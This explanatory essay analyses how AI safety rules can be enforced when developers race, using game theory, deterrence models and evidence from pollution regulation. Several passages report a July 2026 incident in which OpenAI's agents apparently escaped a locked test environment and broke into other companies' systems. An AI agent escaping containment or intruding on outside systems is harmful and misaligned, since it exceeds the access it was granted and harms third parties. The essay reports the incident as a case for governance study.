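# Detecting and punishing violations of AI safety rules when developers race

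## What a safety dial is, and why a rule nobody can check fails in a race

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have many ways to make a system safer. They can test it for longer, keep people in charge of its decisions, or limit its internet access. Many of these measures make the system slower, more expensive or less capable, so a developer that competes with others has a reason to skip them. Governments, researchers and some developers have therefore proposed laws and agreements that would require every developer to take such measures. Such a rule does little unless outsiders can detect and punish violations. The need for enforcement affects which safety measures a rule should require, and researchers have disagreed about which those are.

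### Safety dials and the safety tax

A safety dial is an adjustable feature of an AI system, or of how a developer builds it, that trades capability, speed or cost against safety. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes used the image in 2021, when he argued that such dials are inevitable in artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He was objecting to his colleagues' habit of rejecting a safety proposal as soon as they found a trade-off in it. He thought every proposal has one, and that it is more useful to ask how bad it is.

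Byrnes gave four examples. The clearest is testing before deployment, because staff, money and computing power used to test a system in a closed environment are not available for training the next one. Byrnes allowed that some testing also helps capability by teaching the team how its system behaves, so the trade-off begins only when further testing no longer improves capability enough to justify the resources it uses. The second example is keeping humans in the loop. A developer that stops to study its system, and lets it carry out only plans that people understand, gets results later than one that does neither. The third is access to resources. A system with unfiltered internet access, money and extra computers can do more, but a flaw in its goals can also cause irreversible damage faster. The last is caution about norms and laws. Developers can make a system more or less conservative about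 legal and social limits, and a very conservative one will pass over some actions that would have been good and effective.

Whoever builds an advanced system has to decide how long to test it, how closely to supervise it, what to connect it to and how cautious to make it. These four examples do not prove that every design involves a trade-off, but they are evidence for it because they do not depend on a particular design. A developer would avoid the trade-off only if everyone were already certain that the system was safe, or if further precautions were useless. In the second case, the developer would still face a trade-off in deciding whether to release the system at all.

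The safety tax is what a developer gives up by setting the dial to safe. Most writers call it the alignment tax, where an aligned AI system is one that pursues the goals its developers intend. *Alignment Tax*, an entry on the AI safety research forum LessWrong, counts developer time, extra computing and lost performance as well as money. EA Forum's *Alignment tax* lists two early sources for the idea, a 2017 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the development time that alignment adds and a 2020 talk by Paul Christiano. At one extreme, the tax is zero and nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version. At the other, making the system safe removes all of its performance, so developers must choose between an unsafe system and none. For cases between these extremes, Christiano distinguished between making developers willing to accept the tax and doing research that lowers it.

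### The exchange between Byrnes and Holtman

Byrnes put most of his hope in lowering the tax. He would reject a safety proposal outright only if it put a permanent limit on what the system could do, even with more time, money and computing power, and that limit was too low for the system to help with safety research for stronger systems. For any other proposal, he advised that a lower tax is better. He thought that getting every developer to accept the tax would depend on three things. The first two were the lowest possible tax and people's selfish wish to keep their own AI under control. He left the third blank, hoping that governance specialists would supply a coordination mechanism or legal framework.

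Koen Holtman, a researcher who replied in the comments, thought that the blank line deserved more attention than the tax. He agreed that dials are inevitable, but thought it useless to look for a safety measure that every selfish owner of an AI system would voluntarily adopt, at a safe setting, in the middle of an arms race. He argued that people who work on governance are looking for dials that they can force selfish actors to use, through a law or a social contract between people or governments. Forcing someone to use a dial requires a way to detect and punish them when they don't. A dial is therefore more useful when this detection is easier and more robust, meaning that violators are still likely to be caught after they adapt to it. Holtman was less concerned about the burden on developers, who he expected would complain about any binding rule.

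The two criteria can favor different measures. Suppose one precaution slows a developer by 2 percent and leaves no trace outside the building, while another slows it by 20 percent and shows up in the electricity bill. Ranking measures by the tax alone would favor the first. The second is the better basis for a rule on Holtman's criterion, because nobody could ever show that a developer had dropped the first.

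Byrnes answered that auditability and a low safety tax are separate virtues, and that he wanted both. He compared the safety tax with ordinary taxes, which are already compulsory. Even so, more people willingly pay a tax of 0.1 percent than one of 80 percent, because they weigh the tax against the expense and risks of evading it, such as hiring clever accountants, being fined or imprisoned, moving abroad or getting bad press. Their willingness would be irrelevant only if enforcement were perfect, and he thought almost nothing was perfectly enforced. He thought experimental AGI research would be especially hard to police, because someone could do it in a basement, on a barge or at a secret military base, and because the world already held billions of graphics processors, the chips that run AI, which nobody could trace.

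Byrnes added a line to his original text saying it would help if third parties could read or audit the settings of the important dials, and he accepted that good enforcement is plausibly part of the answer. Holtman wrote that he and Byrnes did not fundamentally disagree and that several independent dimensions matter in designing a safety measure. He conceded that watertight enforcement hardly exists, which he considered a good feature of society, and that people may try to escape enforcement altogether if it becomes too heavy. The level of enforcement is therefore also a dial, with drawbacks at both ends. Holtman still objected that the vocabulary of taxes puts safety dials at a disadvantage, because in American and British politics people who want to stop a government measure tend to call it a tax, while people who want it call it enforcement.

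Holtman was right that cost alone is the wrong yardstick, but calling it "secondary" understates its importance. The tax is what a violator saves by cheating, so it determines how much detection and punishment a rule needs. *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model*, a later essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to contain untrustworthy AI, takes a position between those of the two men. Cost efficiency predicts well what a developer will do if it shares the safety advocate's beliefs but has little time. When the pressure comes from regulators or the public, cost is still one important predictor, but how easily people can understand the demand and verify compliance may matter more. The essay also warns that under Holtman's criterion, lawmakers who choose measures partly because outsiders can verify them may pass over others that would provide more safety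 for the same money.

### Why a promise changes nothing

In AI safety, a race is a contest in which the advantage of being first or ahead is so large that each developer has reason to cut safety. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each set their dial to safe or unsafe. A's payoff is listed first, and the numbers are illustrative, so only their ranking matters.

| | B sets the dial to safe | B sets the dial to unsafe |
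|---|---|---|
| A sets the dial to safe | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A sets the dial to unsafe | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B is safe, A gets 3 by being safe and 4 by being unsafe, because it pulls ahead of B. If B is unsafe, A gets 0 by being safe and 1 by being unsafe. A does better by being unsafe in both cases, and the same holds for B, so each ends up with 1 although both would prefer 3. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to the leading AI companies in July 2026, when more than 1,200 of their employees signed a petition stating that competitive pressure keeps any single company from slowing down.

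Suppose A and B promise each other to choose safe. The promise doesn't change the payoffs in the table. If A believes B, A can get 4 instead of 3 by breaking its word, and if A doubts B, breaking its word saves it from getting 0. A law with an enormous fine makes no difference either if nobody can tell which setting a developer chose, because the fine will never be imposed. A sanction begins to matter when a developer expects it to outweigh the extra point from cheating, and that expectation depends on both the chance of discovery and the size of the fine.

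The payoffs in the table apply to a developer that bears only a small part of the harm its system might do. Byrnes gave reasons to think developers are in that position: AI researchers carry no liability insurance that would make them pay for catastrophic accidents, and he doubted that insurance could work for a catastrophe that left nobody to sue. But a developer that fears its own system enough has different payoffs. If its payoff from being the only unsafe developer falls from 4 to 2, safe becomes the better answer to a safe rival (3 against 2), while unsafe remains the better answer to an unsafe one (1 against 0). Two such developers would keep a promise to be safe if each could see the other keeping it. Developers do have such fear at times. In July 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, disclosed that its AI agents (programs that act on their own over many steps) had escaped a locked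 test environment and broken into other companies' systems. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, Axios reported.

In September 2023 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude chatbot, committed in its safety policy to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, that the policy always had a footnote that would have let Anthropic lower its protections if competitors did not match them. In February 2026 the company dropped the pause commitment. Semafor reported an executive's explanation that unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were racing ahead.

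The commitments that replaced the promise look much like the game with the 2 in it. In the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), they depend on competitors. If Anthropic has strong evidence that every rival with a comparably powerful model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their level of risk reduction, and will delay its own development until it can. It will also delay if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in, and asks other developers to invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety work. If this is right, developers are held back by a lack of evidence at least as much as by a lack of will. But Anthropic has an interest in the outcome, because the argument that nobody can slow down alone also suits a company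 that would rather not slow down. Williams and Freund accept the argument but say it implies that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it does.

### Laws and social contracts

A rule can be a law or a social contract. A law has a court or regulator behind it that can penalize violators against their will. A social contract, in Holtman's sense, is an agreement between companies or states with no court behind it. Only the parties' own reactions to a breach uphold it, such as resuming the race, cutting off trade or publishing what they know. Most agreements between great powers are social contracts because no global authority can enforce them, which *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) lists among the obstacles to AI governance.

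The United States had both kinds in 2026. In September six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a document at the White House pledging to monitor their systems and to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator. The document is a social contract, since its steps are voluntary and no regulation accompanies them, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). California, by contrast, has taken OpenAI to court. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the July break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. A private contract can also have the force of law. Mint's *OpenAI, Anthropic negotiate landmark deal to stress-test each other’s AI models* covered talks on a legally binding agreement under which the two rivals would test each other's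 commercial models, although the tests would not cover unreleased models.

Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* describes four arrangements, ranging between the two kinds, for making developers pause when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities. In the first, only public pressure makes them pause. In the second, they agree among themselves to do so. In the third, they share a single auditor, and in the fourth, the law requires the tests and the pause. Developers disagree about which arrangement to start with. OpenAI argued in June 2026 that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and the accountability mechanisms (quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). John Schulman, chief scientist at the AI company Thinking Machines, signed the July petition but would prefer that the companies design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government steps in, as The Decoder's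 *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported.

Whether a rule is enforced by law or by social contract affects who has to detect a violation. Under a law, a regulator needs evidence that will stand up in court. Under a social contract, rivals have to detect the violation, but they can act on suspicion. This makes their response quicker, but also more likely to punish a developer that complied.

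### What must hold for a rule to bind

Law or social contract, a rule binds a developer in a race only if all of the following hold.

1. An outsider can check the rule. There must be facts that a third party can observe and that settle whether a developer complied. A duty to be careful fails this test, and so may a duty to make a convincing case for safety: Anthropic itself warns that developers may differ widely on what counts as good risk assessment. It also matters who does the checking. Under Anthropic's old policy, a finding that a model had reached a higher threshold would have triggered costly protections or a pause, and the company that stood to pay was the one making the finding.

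2. Somebody detects the breach. The procedures for this go by the name of verification, which *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) defines as whatever could make one party justifiably more confident that another is keeping to the rules. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, start from the principle that any capacity large enough to break an agreement must be under control. Inspectors then have to find the capacity outside the control regime as well as watch what is inside it. *The Tragedy of Productivity* goes as far as to list "verification impossibility" among the obstacles, on the grounds that training can happen covertly and that anyone can copy a finished model. Those are reasons to expect difficulty, and they fall short of showing that detection cannot work.

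3. Somebody attributes the breach to the violator. The July break-in shows the gap between the two. One of the victims was Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it had detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement days before OpenAI connected the activity to its own internal testing, as Fortune (2026) reported. A developer that wanted to hide its part would have had no reason to make that connection known.

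4. The response comes in time. The response window is the period after a violation begins during which a response can still remove its benefit. In a race the benefit is a lead, and a fine that arrives after the violator has won does not take the lead away. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pause between two countries and finds that the window shrinks as computing power grows, because a secret project then needs less time to reach the level at which the others stopped.

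5. The response costs the violator more than the violation gained. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes to begin with diplomacy and economic sanctions. Sanctions of this sort usually hurt the country that imposes them too, so the violator will also ask whether anyone is willing to carry out the threat.

A violator needs only one of the five to fail, and strengthening the others does not make up for it. Under the White House document, for example, OpenAI has promised four outside evaluators "deep access", which ITPro describes as including source code, training data and unfinished versions of its models, so detection inside that company may become quite good. But NPR found evaluators working without a uniform set of rules, so they have little to measure a breach against. And because the steps are voluntary, a signatory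 that abandoned them would owe no fine.

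## How likely detection must be before compliance pays

Economists worked out a general answer to this question when they began to study crime. In *Crime and Punishment*, Gary Becker (1968) assumed that a person commits an offense if he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and money in other ways. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everyone else but stand to gain and lose different amounts. Becker meant the argument to cover tax evasion and white-collar crime as well as robbery, so it extends easily to a company considering skipping a safety test.

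### The deterrence condition

A developer's choice between complying and cheating depends on four quantities. The gain from cheating, g, is everything the developer gets by breaking the safety rules, including the safety tax it avoids and any lead it wins. The sanction, S, is the loss it suffers if it is found in violation. The detection probability, p, is the chance that a violator is sanctioned, and the false-alarm probability, f, is the chance that a compliant developer is.

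Suppose a developer earns V by complying when inspectors make no mistakes. With false alarms, it expects V − fS. If it cheats, it expects V + g − pS. Compliance pays when the first amount is at least as large as the second. V appears on both sides and drops out, which leaves:

(p − f)S ≥ g

Cheating raises the risk of a sanction from f to p. For compliance to pay, that increase multiplied by the size of the sanction, S, must be at least as large as the gain from cheating, g, so p must be at least f + g/S. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) derive the same condition in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* and credit a 1986 model by Png with bringing both kinds of error into Becker's theory. The condition assumes that the developer is risk neutral, meaning that it cares only about the average outcome.

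In the payoff table of the previous section, g is 1 whether the rival is safe or unsafe. If the sanction is 5 on the same scale and there are no false alarms, p must be at least 0.2. At any higher p, the developer does better by being safe, whatever it believes about its rival. A promise alone could not achieve this. If one complying developer in ten is wrongly sanctioned, p must be at least 0.3.

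Suppose research lowers the tax the dial imposes, so that g falls to 0.2. Without false alarms, p then needs to be only 0.04. This illustrates Byrnes's reply to Holtman that a lower tax makes a rule easier to enforce. But g also includes the lead gained by cheating. In a close race, a precaution that delays a developer by two weeks may decide who comes first, so cheating can still bring a large gain even when the tax is small.

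If the gain from cheating, g, exceeds the sanction, S, even certain detection won't deter a developer. One that expects to gain 6 from cheating will accept a sanction of 5 and still come out 1 ahead.

A lawmaker can also use the condition to work out how large the sanction must be. If p is 0.2 and there are no false alarms, the sanction must be five times the gain. Hylton and Miceli trace a related idea back at least to Jeremy Bentham: courts should multiply damages by 1/p to make up for the offenders who escape. They estimate that the best multiplier for the tort system, in which people sue for injuries, is roughly two. A regulator that set its fine at twice the gain and imposed it on one violator in five would take back only 40 percent of the gain on average.

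### False alarms

False alarms matter more when g is small. When g is 0.2, a false-alarm probability f of 0.1 raises the required detection probability p from 0.04 to 0.14. If p is no higher than f, no sanction is large enough to deter violations, because complying doesn't lower a developer's chance of being punished.

Inspectors who accept weaker evidence catch more violators but also accuse more innocent developers. Suppose strict inspectors, who insist on strong evidence, catch 30% of violators (p = 0.3) and accuse 5% of innocent developers (f = 0.05), while inspectors who act on rumors catch 50% (p = 0.5) and accuse 35% (f = 0.35). If S is 5, cheating raises a developer's expected penalty by 1.25 under the strict inspectors but by only 0.75 under the others. Only the strict inspectors would therefore deter a developer who gains 1 from cheating.

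Rizzolli and Stanca tested how letting thieves escape and fining honest players each affected stealing among students in Milan. Each player had €10, could steal €10 from a partner, and faced a fine of €10. When every thief paid the fine and no honest player did, 29.2 percent stole. This rose to 81.3 percent when half of the thieves escaped, and to 86.5 percent when all thieves paid but half of the honest players did too. The condition for compliance to pay explains most of the increase. Without errors, being honest lowered a player's expected fine by €10, which equaled the gain from stealing. With either error, it lowered the expected fine by only €5. Some players stayed honest even when stealing paid, so the condition describes a tendency.

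In a second study with new participants, 91.7 percent stole when innocent players could be wrongly fined, compared with 75.0 percent when thieves could escape a fine. The difference disappeared when Rizzolli and Stanca adjusted the players' starting money so that stealing offered the same expected benefit in both cases. They conclude that the players disliked risk, and that the risk of a fine mattered more to an innocent player who might lose everything than to a thief with money to spare.

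Some false alarms do not weaken deterrence in this way. Lando (2004), in *Does Wrongful Conviction Lower Deterrence?*, separates mistakes about what someone did from mistakes about who did it. If an auditor misreads a log and concludes that a developer skipped a test it had run, the developer could have skipped the test, saved its cost and been no worse off. The f in the condition refers to this kind of mistake. But if investigators blame a developer for a break-in by another company's agents, the developer runs that risk whether or not it keeps the rules, so the risk adds the same amount to both sides of the comparison and cancels out.

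Lando considers several indirect ways that blaming the wrong person could still affect deterrence, for example by ending the search for the real offender. He expects these effects to be small, largely because many people share the risk of a wrongful conviction. That reason is weaker for the most advanced AI systems, because only a few companies build them.

Errors can also make developers more careful than the rule requires. The condition assumes a choice between safe and unsafe, but developers can often choose a level of care in between. Lando gives the example of a driver who stays well below the speed limit because the police measure speed inaccurately. A developer could likewise test for longer than the law demands so that auditors don't mistake it for a violator. Developers have this incentive only if extra care lowers their risk of being accused. If measurements are so poor that care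 hardly affects the verdict, drivers have little reason not to speed.

A developer can also leave, and Raskolnikov and Dari-Mattiacci (2021) point out that models of deterrence often overlook the choice to give up the regulated activity. With S at 5 and f at 0.1, a complying developer in the table expects 2.5 instead of 3. If it could earn 2.7 in a country without the rule, it would move there even though it had no wish to cheat. In the tax system they study, an audit at least frees the taxpayer from uncertainty about the future, while a higher penalty brings the taxpayer no benefit. A safety audit could offer a similar benefit if developers that passed were protected from later accusations over the same system.

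### Delay

In a race, a finding counts only if it comes within the response window. Suppose findings arrive at a steady rate of m per month for as long as a violation lasts. The chance of escaping for one month is exp(−m), where exp is the exponential function, and the chance of escaping for w months is exp(−mw). The probability of a finding within the window is therefore:

p = 1 − exp(−mw)

For p to reach 0.2, mw must be about 0.223. With a window of 12 months, m must be about 0.019 per month, which means an average wait of 54 months for a finding. With a window of 3 months, m must be about 0.074 per month, which means an average wait of 13 months. These rates are enough because the sanction is five times the gain, so inspectors need to catch only one violator in five in time. The table gives the required rates for a sanction of 5.

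| Gain from cheating (g) | False-alarm probability (f) | Required p | Monthly rate, 12-month window | Monthly rate, 3-month window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.019 | 0.074 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.119 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.003 | 0.014 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.013 | 0.050 |

Investigators also need time to identify the violator, and governments or rivals need time to react. If these steps take two months of a three-month window, only one month remains to detect the violation, and the detection rate required for a p of 0.2 triples to 0.223 per month. Gan's model, in which the window shrinks as computing power grows, implies that inspectors must get steadily faster to maintain the same deterrence.

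Inspectors may not find violations at a steady rate. Suppose they visit once a year and always recognize an ongoing violation. If the developer cannot predict the date, a three-month violation has a one-in-four chance of being caught. If the developer knows the date, it can start the day after the inspectors leave and finish before they return, so the chance of detection is zero. Keeping the date secret therefore matters more for short violations.

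The formula also leaves out violations detected after the window closes. This is correct if the sanction works only by taking away the violator's lead, as when rivals resume the race. But a later fine can still deter a developer if it is larger than what the lead was worth.

### Violators who adapt

Holtman wanted detection to be easy and robust. A regulator can measure ease by how much a check costs for each percentage point it adds to p, the probability of detection, and robustness by how far p falls once violators know about the check and work around it. In *Detection Avoidance*, Sanchirico (2006) says that half of law enforcement is what governments do to catch violators and the other half is what violators do to escape. He criticizes the theory for largely ignoring the second half.

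Suppose a law requires certain tests before a system's release. A developer gains 1 by skipping them and faces a sanction of 5 if caught, and there are no false alarms. The regulator's staff can either read developers' reports on their own tests or rerun a random sample of the tests. Once developers know about either check, they can spend 0.1 to get around it. All these figures are invented.

| | Reading reports | Rerunning tests |
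|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $1 million | $3 million |
| p before violators adapt | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Cost per percentage point before | $25,000 | $100,000 |
| p after violators adapt | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Cost per percentage point after | $200,000 | $120,000 |
| Violator's net gain after adapting | 0.65 | −0.35 |

In the first year, both checks deter violations, and reading reports appears to be the better choice because it costs less. Then developers learn to write reports that hide violations. A violator now gains 1, spends 0.1 on evasion and expects to pay 0.25 in sanctions, for a net gain of 0.65. The same effort does little against inspectors who run the tests themselves, so cheating still loses money under that check. A pilot program that measured the detection probability p before anyone had a reason to evade the check would have led the regulator to choose reading reports, which was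 the wrong choice.

The cost of evading detection also deters violations. If evasion costs e and reduces the probability of detection to p′, compliance pays when e + p′S is at least g, assuming no false alarms. Reading reports would be enough to make compliance pay if a convincing false report cost a developer at least 0.75.

A regulator might prefer to keep the cheap check and raise the sanction. Becker gave the classic argument for this. Raising p requires more police, judges and juries, whereas a fine costs society almost nothing because someone else receives the money. If offenders are risk neutral, society can lower p almost to zero and raise the fine enough to keep pS the same. Becker thought these savings might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries caught few criminals but punished them severely.

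This argument is weaker when developers can respond to a larger sanction by spending more on evasion. If the sanction in the example rises from 5 to 20, a developer that spends 0.1 on evasion expects to lose 0.1 overall. But if spending 0.3 lowers p to 0.02, the developer expects to pay 0.4 in sanctions and keep a net gain of 0.3, so it still cheats.

Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) found this effect in a model of companies that secretly fix prices. Tougher punishment leads the companies to spend more on hiding, which lowers p, and they may respond to a higher fine by overcharging customers more. In the model this happens only under a leniency program, which reduces penalties for companies that confess. Hiding can also fall when the fine rises. *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* describes a model in which the regulator raises the fine and monitors less. Violators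 then have less reason to hide because there is less monitoring to defeat, and the largest possible fine may again be best.

Large sanctions have other limits. With a sanction S of 20 and a false-alarm rate f of 0.1, a developer that follows the rules loses, on average, 2 of its 3 points to false alarms. Becker suggested that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is severe. Statutes often cap fines, and a company cannot pay more than it owns.

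### When a dial needs no enforcement

Heyes (1998), in *Making Things Stick*, claims that environmental rules are useful only insofar as companies can be persuaded to comply, fully or partly. Holtman makes a similar claim about safety dials. Persuasion covers more than detection and punishment, and the condition shows when a developer will comply without either. If g is zero or negative, compliance pays even when p is zero, provided there are no false alarms.

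A developer will comply without any threat of punishment if the safe setting requires no sacrifice, as with testing that also improves capability. It will also comply if its own expected loss from an accident exceeds the gain from the unsafe setting. Suppose the unsafe setting is worth 1 but adds ten percentage points to the chance of an accident in which the developer would lose 12. The expected loss is 1.2, so the developer chooses the safe setting without any law. If the added risk is only five points, the expected loss is 0.6 and the net gain from the unsafe setting is 0.4. With a penalty S of 5, the regulator then needs a detection probability p of 0.08. The calculation includes only the developer's own loss because harm to everyone else, though a reason to have the rule, doesn't make a selfish developer follow it.

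Detection without punishment can be enough for some developers. The developer in the previous section that fears its own system, and gets only 2 from being the only unsafe one, prefers to match its rival. If it thinks the rival will be safe with probability r, it expects 3r from being safe and 2r + (1 − r), or 1 + r, from being unsafe. Being safe is therefore at least as good when r is 0.5 or higher. Monitoring that makes each developer at least that confident that the other is safe can keep both safe without a fine.

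Employees can sometimes enforce safety measures in place of a regulator. Redwood Research describes safety-minded staff who threaten to quit unless the company changes its policies. Because they work there, they can tell whether the company adopts the measures they ask for. They can choose the measures that provide the most safety for their cost, but their bargaining power limits how much safety they can get.

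### Developers that misjudge their position

The condition depends on what a developer believes about its system's safety. A developer that is sure its system is safe expects no accident loss to offset the gain, so it puts g at 1 even if a better-informed observer would put it below zero. A rule designed for the average developer will therefore fail to deter the most confident one, which may also be the most dangerous.

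Overconfidence about detection has a similar effect. Suppose the true p is 0.3, but a developer thinks it is clever enough to lower it to 0.1. With S at 5, it expects a penalty of 0.5 and a gain of 1, so it cheats. Inspectors catch three in ten such developers, who then pay a sanction that did not deter them. Raising the fine has only a third of the effect on them that the regulator expects. Publicizing how inspectors caught earlier violators might do more, because it corrects the mistaken belief.

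A developer may also break a rule without knowing it. OpenAI, for example, did not at first connect the July 2026 break-in to its own tests. Such a developer isn't weighing a gain against a sanction, but the threat of a sanction can still affect its earlier decision about how closely to watch its own systems. But if developers face the full sanction for violations they find and report themselves, they also have a reason not to look. A lower sanction for those who report promptly would reduce this problem, but it would also do less to deter deliberate violations by developers prepared to confess.

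Factories face a milder version of the same difficulty. Earnhart and Friesen (2014), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, note that weather and human error affect whether a plant meets its pollution limits, so even a careful company always faces some chance of a fine. They argue that the standard theory still works as long as this chance is sufficiently lower for companies that comply than for violators.

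### Certainty and severity in other industries

For a risk-neutral developer that faces no false alarms, doubling the probability of detection, p, has the same effect as doubling the punishment, S. People with experience of the courts tend to think that certainty matters more. Becker quotes a British lord's view that "Certainty of detection is far more important than severity of punishment." In Becker's theory, this is true only if offenders like risk. In early studies of seven kinds of serious crime in the United States, the number of offenses usually responded more to the probability of conviction than to the punishment, which supports the lord's view. A developer about to lose a race may also behave as if it liked risk, since bankruptcy limits its losses and winning might save it.

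Later evidence is mixed. Earnhart and Friesen report that the likelihood of a penalty has a larger effect than its size in general crime data, while laboratory experiments have found the opposite. Their own study compares the wastewater pollution released by 508 large American chemical plants from 1995 to 2001 with what each plant's permit allowed. When penalties were both likely and large, raising either the likelihood or the size reduced pollution, and likelihood had the stronger effect. When enforcement was weak, raising either one was followed by more pollution.

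Earnhart and Friesen attribute the result for weak enforcement to a loss of goodwill. Some managers comply because they want to obey the law or cooperate with regulators, and threats can weaken that wish. Suppose a developer's goodwill is worth 0.3 to it when no one threatens it. A weak rule adds an expected sanction of 0.1 but lowers the goodwill to 0.1, so the developer's total incentive to comply falls from 0.3 to 0.2. If AI developers react the same way, a token enforcement program could do more harm than a voluntary one. The study also found that the certainty and severity of punishment strengthen each other's effect, so there is reason to doubt that a huge fine can replace inspections.

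Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one more fine increased compliance among paper mills much more than one more inspection did, and that sanctions without a financial penalty had no detectable effect. This is stronger evidence that inspections need consequences than that the likelihood of punishment matters little compared with its severity. An inspection may find nothing, whereas a fine shows other companies that the regulator both finds violations and punishes them. Earnhart and Friesen also object that the monetary value of fines, which Shimshack and Ward used to measure severity, mixes the likelihood of punishment with its size.

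The size of the company may also matter. *When and Why do Plants Comply?* (Gray and Shadbegian, 2005) studied air pollution at 116 pulp and paper mills between 1979 and 1990. Mills owned by larger companies responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions. If the same is true of the largest AI companies, inspections alone will do little to improve their compliance.

Shimshack's *Environmental Enforcement and Compliance* reviews research on pollution, workplace safety and taxes and concludes that inspections and sanctions deter violations, but that deterrence doesn't fully explain how companies behave. The chemical plants, for example, released on average only 32 percent of the pollution their permits allowed. They were also much easier to monitor than an AI developer. Each plant measured its own discharges, usually every month, and sent the figures to the regulator, and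 employees who falsified them could go to prison. The regulator could compare each figure with a numerical limit in the plant's permit, but most AI safety precautions have no comparable measurement.

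## What race models and experiments find about detection and sanctions

The deterrence condition takes the gain from cheating as given, but in a race that gain depends on what rivals do, how close they are and what each developer knows about the others. Game theorists have modeled AI races with these factors, and two 2026 studies report how people and language models play such a race. The game-theoretic models suggest that catching a violator changes little in a short race unless the response also threatens the violator's lead.

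### Knowing a rival's capability

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents an early formal model of an AI race. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety level wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its system works as intended. If the system fails, the disaster leaves every team with nothing. A team that wins safely gets 1, and a team that loses to a safe winner gets between 0 and 1, depending on how hostile the teams are to each other.

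Information can make the race more dangerous, because teams that know more about capabilities, including their own, take more risks. For example, suppose there are two teams, each equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, and so hostile that losing to a safe rival is as bad as a disaster. If neither team knows any capability, each does best with a safety level of 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50 percent. If both capabilities are public, the stronger team sets its safety level equal to its lead, because if it chose any more safety, the weaker team could overtake it by cutting its own. The average lead is one third, so the average risk rises to about 67 percent. Disaster becomes less likely when one team is far ahead, but much more likely when the race is close.

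Keeping capabilities secret from rivals would not necessarily reduce the risk. In this example, the risk is also 67 percent when each team knows only its own capability, and developers can hardly avoid testing their own systems.

Teams in this model choose their safety levels at the same time, so none can see another's choice and respond to it. The result is therefore a reason for caution about revealing who is ahead, but it leaves open whether verifying safety levels would help. In practice it is hard to verify safety without revealing capability, because an inspector who examines a developer's systems for violations also learns how advanced they are. An inspector who reported only whether the developer had complied would give rivals less reason to cut safety. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) have since modeled how uncertainty and information affect risk-taking in technology races between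 states.

### When safety is better for everyone but does not spread

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model a race in which each developer makes a safe or an unsafe move in each of many rounds. A safe move has a cost and advances the developer one step, while an unsafe move is free and advances it s steps, where s is greater than 1. The first to complete W steps wins a prize, B, and developers that finish together share it. An unsafe developer may also suffer a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, with probability p_r if it is unsafe throughout.

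In a short race, the prize is worth far more than anything a developer can earn during it. The table shows a developer's expected prize per round, in units of B/W.

| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 1/2 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | s(1 − p_r) | s(1 − p_r)/2 |

Two safe developers share the prize. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole prize if it avoids disaster. The factor s appears because an unsafe developer reaches the prize sooner and so earns more per round.

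Two thresholds for p_r follow from the table. Developers are better off if all are safe than if all are unsafe when 1/2 exceeds s(1 − p_r)/2, which means that p_r is above 1 − 1/s. They may still not become safe. Han and colleagues assume that developers tend to copy whichever strategy earns more, and occasionally try another at random. Safety is then more likely to take over if it earns more than unsafe behaviour against an even mix of safe and unsafe rivals, which requires p_r to be above 1 − 1/(3s).

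If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, the boundaries are disaster risks of 0.33 and 0.78. Above 0.78, in what Han and colleagues call the compliance zone, the danger is enough to keep developers acting safely. Below 0.33, in the innovation zone, unsafe development spreads and leaves developers better off on average. In the dilemma zone, between the two boundaries, all developers would do better if all were safe, but unsafe development spreads. At a disaster risk of 0.6, for example, each developer gets a payoff of 0.5 if both are safe and 0.3 if both are unsafe, but an unsafe developer with a safe rival gets 0.6.

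In the upper part of the dilemma zone, where p_r is above about 0.67, being unsafe against a safe rival yields less than 0.5. Developers there have the same payoffs as the fearful developer in the first section, so monitoring alone might keep them behaving safely. Below about 0.67, the rule also needs a sanction.

Adding competitors widens the range of disaster risks in which developers need to coordinate. With five developers, the lower boundary stays at 0.33, but the upper boundary rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because a single unsafe developer can take the prize from all the others and a larger group is more likely to contain one. The benefit of coordinating stays the same. At a disaster risk of 0.6, developers that are all safe still earn two thirds more than developers that are all unsafe.

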